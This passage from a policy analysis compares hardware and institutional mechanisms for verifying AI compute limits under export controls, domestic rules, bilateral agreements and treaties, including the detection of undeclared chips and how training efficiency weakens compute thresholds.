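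Neither version is better on every criterion, so the overall ranking depends on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose a ministry scores each version out of four on readiness, coverage of existing chips and resistance to a state adversary. The firmware might get 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7, and the circuits 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 6. If the ministry keeps the same scores but counts resistance twice, the circuits lead by 9 to 8.

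Adding up marks also assumes that a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A low price does not make up for a lock that can be removed by a hostile state receiving the chips, though the same lock may be good enough to hinder small smuggling rings. IAPS argues that a mechanism that can be evaded can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests improving weak licensing with tamper-evident measures such as security cameras. The combination might work where inspectors can access the data centre, even if the firmware would score badly by itself.

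A low readiness rating can also be a reason to invest. Ansari singles out four mechanisms for early research funding: counting operations on the chip, records that prove how a model was trained, claims checked by a guarantee processor, and licences enforced by the hardware. All four are on the third step of the scale and have no working prototype. A government that funded only the highest-rated mechanisms would mostly pay for inspections, export controls and better use of cloud companies' records.

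## 2026: Matching designs to export controls, domestic rules and treaties

A ministry should weigh readiness, coverage and resistance to attack according to its aim. Ansari therefore also judged how well each of the 20 mechanisms suits four settings: one country's rules, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and self-regulation by companies. The table groups the best matches by how close they are to being ready.

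| Setting | Usable now or after some engineering | Needs research first |
|---|---|---|
| One country's rules | Cloud companies' records and their power to refuse customers; recognising AI training; identity checks on cloud customers; legal reporting duties | Trusted execution environments that attest to a workload |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks; attestation with existing security features; export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment | Attestation that withstands a state; remote disablement |
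| Treaty with inspectors | Inspections; power monitoring; a chip registry; controls on chipmaking equipment | Counting operations on the chip; records of training runs; claims checked by a guarantee processor; off-switches; training that several parties must approve |
| Self-regulation | Cloud companies' records and their power to refuse customers; internal licensing policies | Trusted execution environments that attest to a workload |

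### Stopping the diversion of exported chips

An exporting government needs to know that a chip has not reached a forbidden country or user, but not what the chip computes. Ansari treats the existing US controls as a one-sided version of an agreement between two states, so location checks and attestation suit them well.

Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 export rule defined the relevant chips successfully, because buyers who had found legal ways around the earlier rule turned to smuggling. This slightly overstates the rule's success, since Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new definition. But the smuggling suggests that the controls on the most powerful chips mainly lack enforcement after the sale, which a location check can help provide.

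Location checks miss chips that are switched off or rented to a forbidden customer, and they cannot stop a diverted chip from working. A cloud company's customer records are better evidence of rentals than anything on the chip. Stricter enforcement may also backfire. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the development of the rival's own chip industry, whose products would contain no American mechanism.

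In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that export controls delay the spread of a dangerous capability but may not contain it permanently. As the cost of reproducing the capability falls, more groups find it worth acquiring, even if the controls stay the same. Governments can lengthen the delay by using enforcement methods such as location checks, whose costs rise more slowly than those of inspections as the number of groups to watch grows.

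### Checking domestic reports of large training runs

To enforce a threshold such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a regulator has to know how much computation went into each model and whether the developer left out any runs. Ansari found that regulators rely on developers' own figures. Neither the EU nor the UK had an independent technical way to check them, and the US had not created one before it revoked its reporting rule.

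For rented chips, the cloud company's billing records are a good start for measuring how much computing a customer uses. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing the work among several companies. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, could have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>. Cloud companies would have to share records to detect work divided among them.

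The records would also have to cross borders. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose member governments adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This would not require a formal treaty.

Hardware features would add the most where a developer owns its data centre and no cloud company keeps records. A company that can be fined or searched has more to lose from tampering than a smuggler does, so moderately secure counters might be enough if they are checked against the electricity bill.

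Accurate counts of computation would not close gaps in the law. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari cites, describe a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a similarly capable product below the threshold. A meter would record both runs, but if the law covered only the released model, the developer would have broken no rule. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation and would be easy to miss.

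### An agreement between two rival states

Two rival states that agree to limit AI training have to check each other's data centres without relying on the other's honesty or giving away their own secrets. Some of the mechanisms Ansari matches to this setting are of limited use for these checks. Export controls are measures one state imposes on another, and a location check can't show that a chip in a declared data centre is being used as agreed. Verification would depend largely on attestation that can withstand attack by a state, which nobody has built yet.

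Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in it, one designed and made by each bloc. The device would lock unless their outputs matched, so neither bloc could cheat by using a backdoor in its own processor. The blocs could also place one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie hope the security parts would remain cheap compared with the AI chip, so that an increase in added cost from, say, 5% to 10% would be acceptable. Other countries could trust the device as long as the two blocs did not collude.

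The matching rule has a drawback, though. Either bloc could secretly design its processor to disagree on command, which would lock the other's chips.

In another version, each bloc would build the enclosures for its rival's chips, giving it a strong incentive to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc build its rival's guarantee processors as well, because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

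Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, including taking detailed images of the circuits. This would give a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if someone had tampered with 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if they had tampered with ten. Random testing therefore protects much better against secret training than against model theft. Ten chips are far too few to train an advanced model, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

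### A treaty with an inspection body

A treaty among many states would need a record of the whole path from factory to data centre. Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories, chipmaking machines, data centres and AI chips, with or without guarantee processors, and inspect all of them at random. They think the register would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if chips without the mechanism were not a concern.

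Ansari compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A chip registry would serve the same purpose as nuclear material accounts, and controls on chipmaking equipment would resemble those on uranium enrichment. But chips are harder to track than uranium because they give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. This is true of mechanisms that would measure or restrict what chips do, such as on-chip counters, training records and off-switches. It is less true of treaties as a whole, because inspections, power monitoring, registries and controls on chipmaking equipment also suit treaties and are much closer to ready. A treaty that began with these could track declared chips and their electricity use, but would provide much weaker evidence about which models the chips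 had trained.

The missing mechanisms may arrive too late. Governments can insist on new chip features only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all the advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this leverage is gone by about 2032, and in the optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. CNAS estimates that if companies started at the end of 2026, the new chips would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, probably too late in the first scenario but with at least a year to spare in the second. The 2032 and 2036 dates are rough because they depend on how quickly China builds its own factories and how quickly developers learn to train models with fewer chips or with chips in separate locations.

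Ansari advises governments to fund the research now instead of passing laws that assume the mechanisms exist. In the meantime, they could agree on standards for chip registries and for checking cloud customers' identities. They could also start with domestic rules, move on to agreements between two states, and then negotiate a wider treaty. Nuclear arms control developed in a similar order.

### Chips that nobody has declared

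Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors must therefore prevent escape from control, which happens when a monitored data centre breaks the rules. They must also prevent uncontrolled acquisition, by ensuring that newly made chips go only to monitored data centres, and detect hidden capacity, which consists of existing chips that nobody has declared.

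Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements and verification plans and found 15 kinds for preventing escape, 11 for preventing uncontrolled acquisition and eight for detecting hidden capacity. Two of the proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, had no policy for finding hidden chips, which is a serious omission. The counts are a crude measure of attention, since one good satellite programme could be more effective than several weak measures.

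Most hardware-enabled mechanisms help prevent chips from escaping oversight. But if a state declares a million chips and keeps another 10,000 in a warehouse, every declared chip can prove that it is following the rules without revealing the hidden ones. An inspector might notice the hidden chips if the factory had registered them and they failed to respond. Expiring licences would eventually stop them from working, wherever they were. Neither measure helps with chips that were sold before there was a registry and have no licence check.

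Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think other records could account for much of the remainder, leaving about a million unexplained. Finding the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific data centres, although it had searched only for the largest sites.

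Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size might fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the equipment stands out. Smaller sites look much more ordinary:

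| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which a program that examined satellite images found every larger data centre and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records might not reveal them, because an owner could generate its own power.

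Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection will fail first as the facility needed for a violation shrinks. The other two tasks start from known chips. New chips are relatively easy to follow because only three companies make the fast memory they need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a treaty controlled all new chips, inspectors would need to find the hidden stock only once. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation.

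### When a powerful model needs less computation

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the compute limit, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations across the four proposals that set an outright ban. A container with 100 H100s could break the lowest limit in 9.5 months, while even a 10 MW site would need eight years to break the highest.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that the higher limits would miss important models. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable anywhere, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A 10 MW site could perform that many in about nine and a half months, but to match those models its owner would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, which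 are secret.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, warning that a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone. Anthropic had described that figure as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

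Location checks and rules about who may use a chip remain the most effective after such gains, because they do not depend on how many operations the chip performs. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen violates the export rules whatever it computes. These designs still lose some of their value, since fewer diverted chips are enough to train a dangerous model. Regulators might also have to extend them to older chips and gaming processors.

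Designs that measure or limit training are more exposed. Ansari expects that limits on operations, licences for training runs and software that recognises training will need constant adjustment and, eventually, support from tests of what models can do. If the rule is updatable, lowering a limit is easier than gathering enough evidence to enforce it. In Shavit's scheme, for example, finding a run one-thirteenth the size takes about 13 times as many inspections. A limit on the number of connected chips would have to fall too. Low limits also affect more harmless work. Puri, whom Ansari cites, warns that limits strict enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many academic and commercial projects.

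A developer can also move computation from training to use. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations but might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the finished model spent longer reasoning or tried each problem many times. None of the threshold rules Ansari examined covers this. Of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, 15 rely on technology companies already operate, but Ansari found none adequate against a capable state running its own models.

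Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, so those developers will stay ahead. They argue that an agreement would only have to govern the most advanced models at any given time, and that leading developers could use these models to defend against weaker ones. This is a reasonable answer if the main worry is that one state will gain a decisive lead. It is less reassuring about a model that can help design a biological weapon, which remains dangerous after better models exist unless the defences have been built. Aarne and Petrie also expect states to keep renegotiating the thresholds. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold suggests that some companies would accept this, but rival governments could easily take longer to agree on a change than developers take to improve training again.

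The day after Anthropic's announcement, the user backslashN raised the same problem on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), calling the figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more computation. Nesov guessed that one of them took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, the most dangerous abilities may need large clusters for now, but a threefold reduction would shorten the time a hidden site needs by two-thirds.

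Regulators could limit something other than the size of a single run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this measure, including that it does not reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Chips could not enforce such a limit by counting operations, so someone would have to test the model, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment.

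Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they divide their computing power among uses such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. Independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent disaster without a stronger agreement afterwards.

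*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers some support for limiting research computing as a whole. The evaluator METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in computing power for experiments.

A cap on research would not depend on the size of any one run, so a developer could not avoid it by training more efficiently or splitting a run into pieces. Meters could help auditors confirm the total chip-hours, and software could distinguish much of the training from customer use. But an experiment to make a model safer can use chips in the same way as one to make it more capable, so auditors would still need to see the developer's research plans and talk to its staff.
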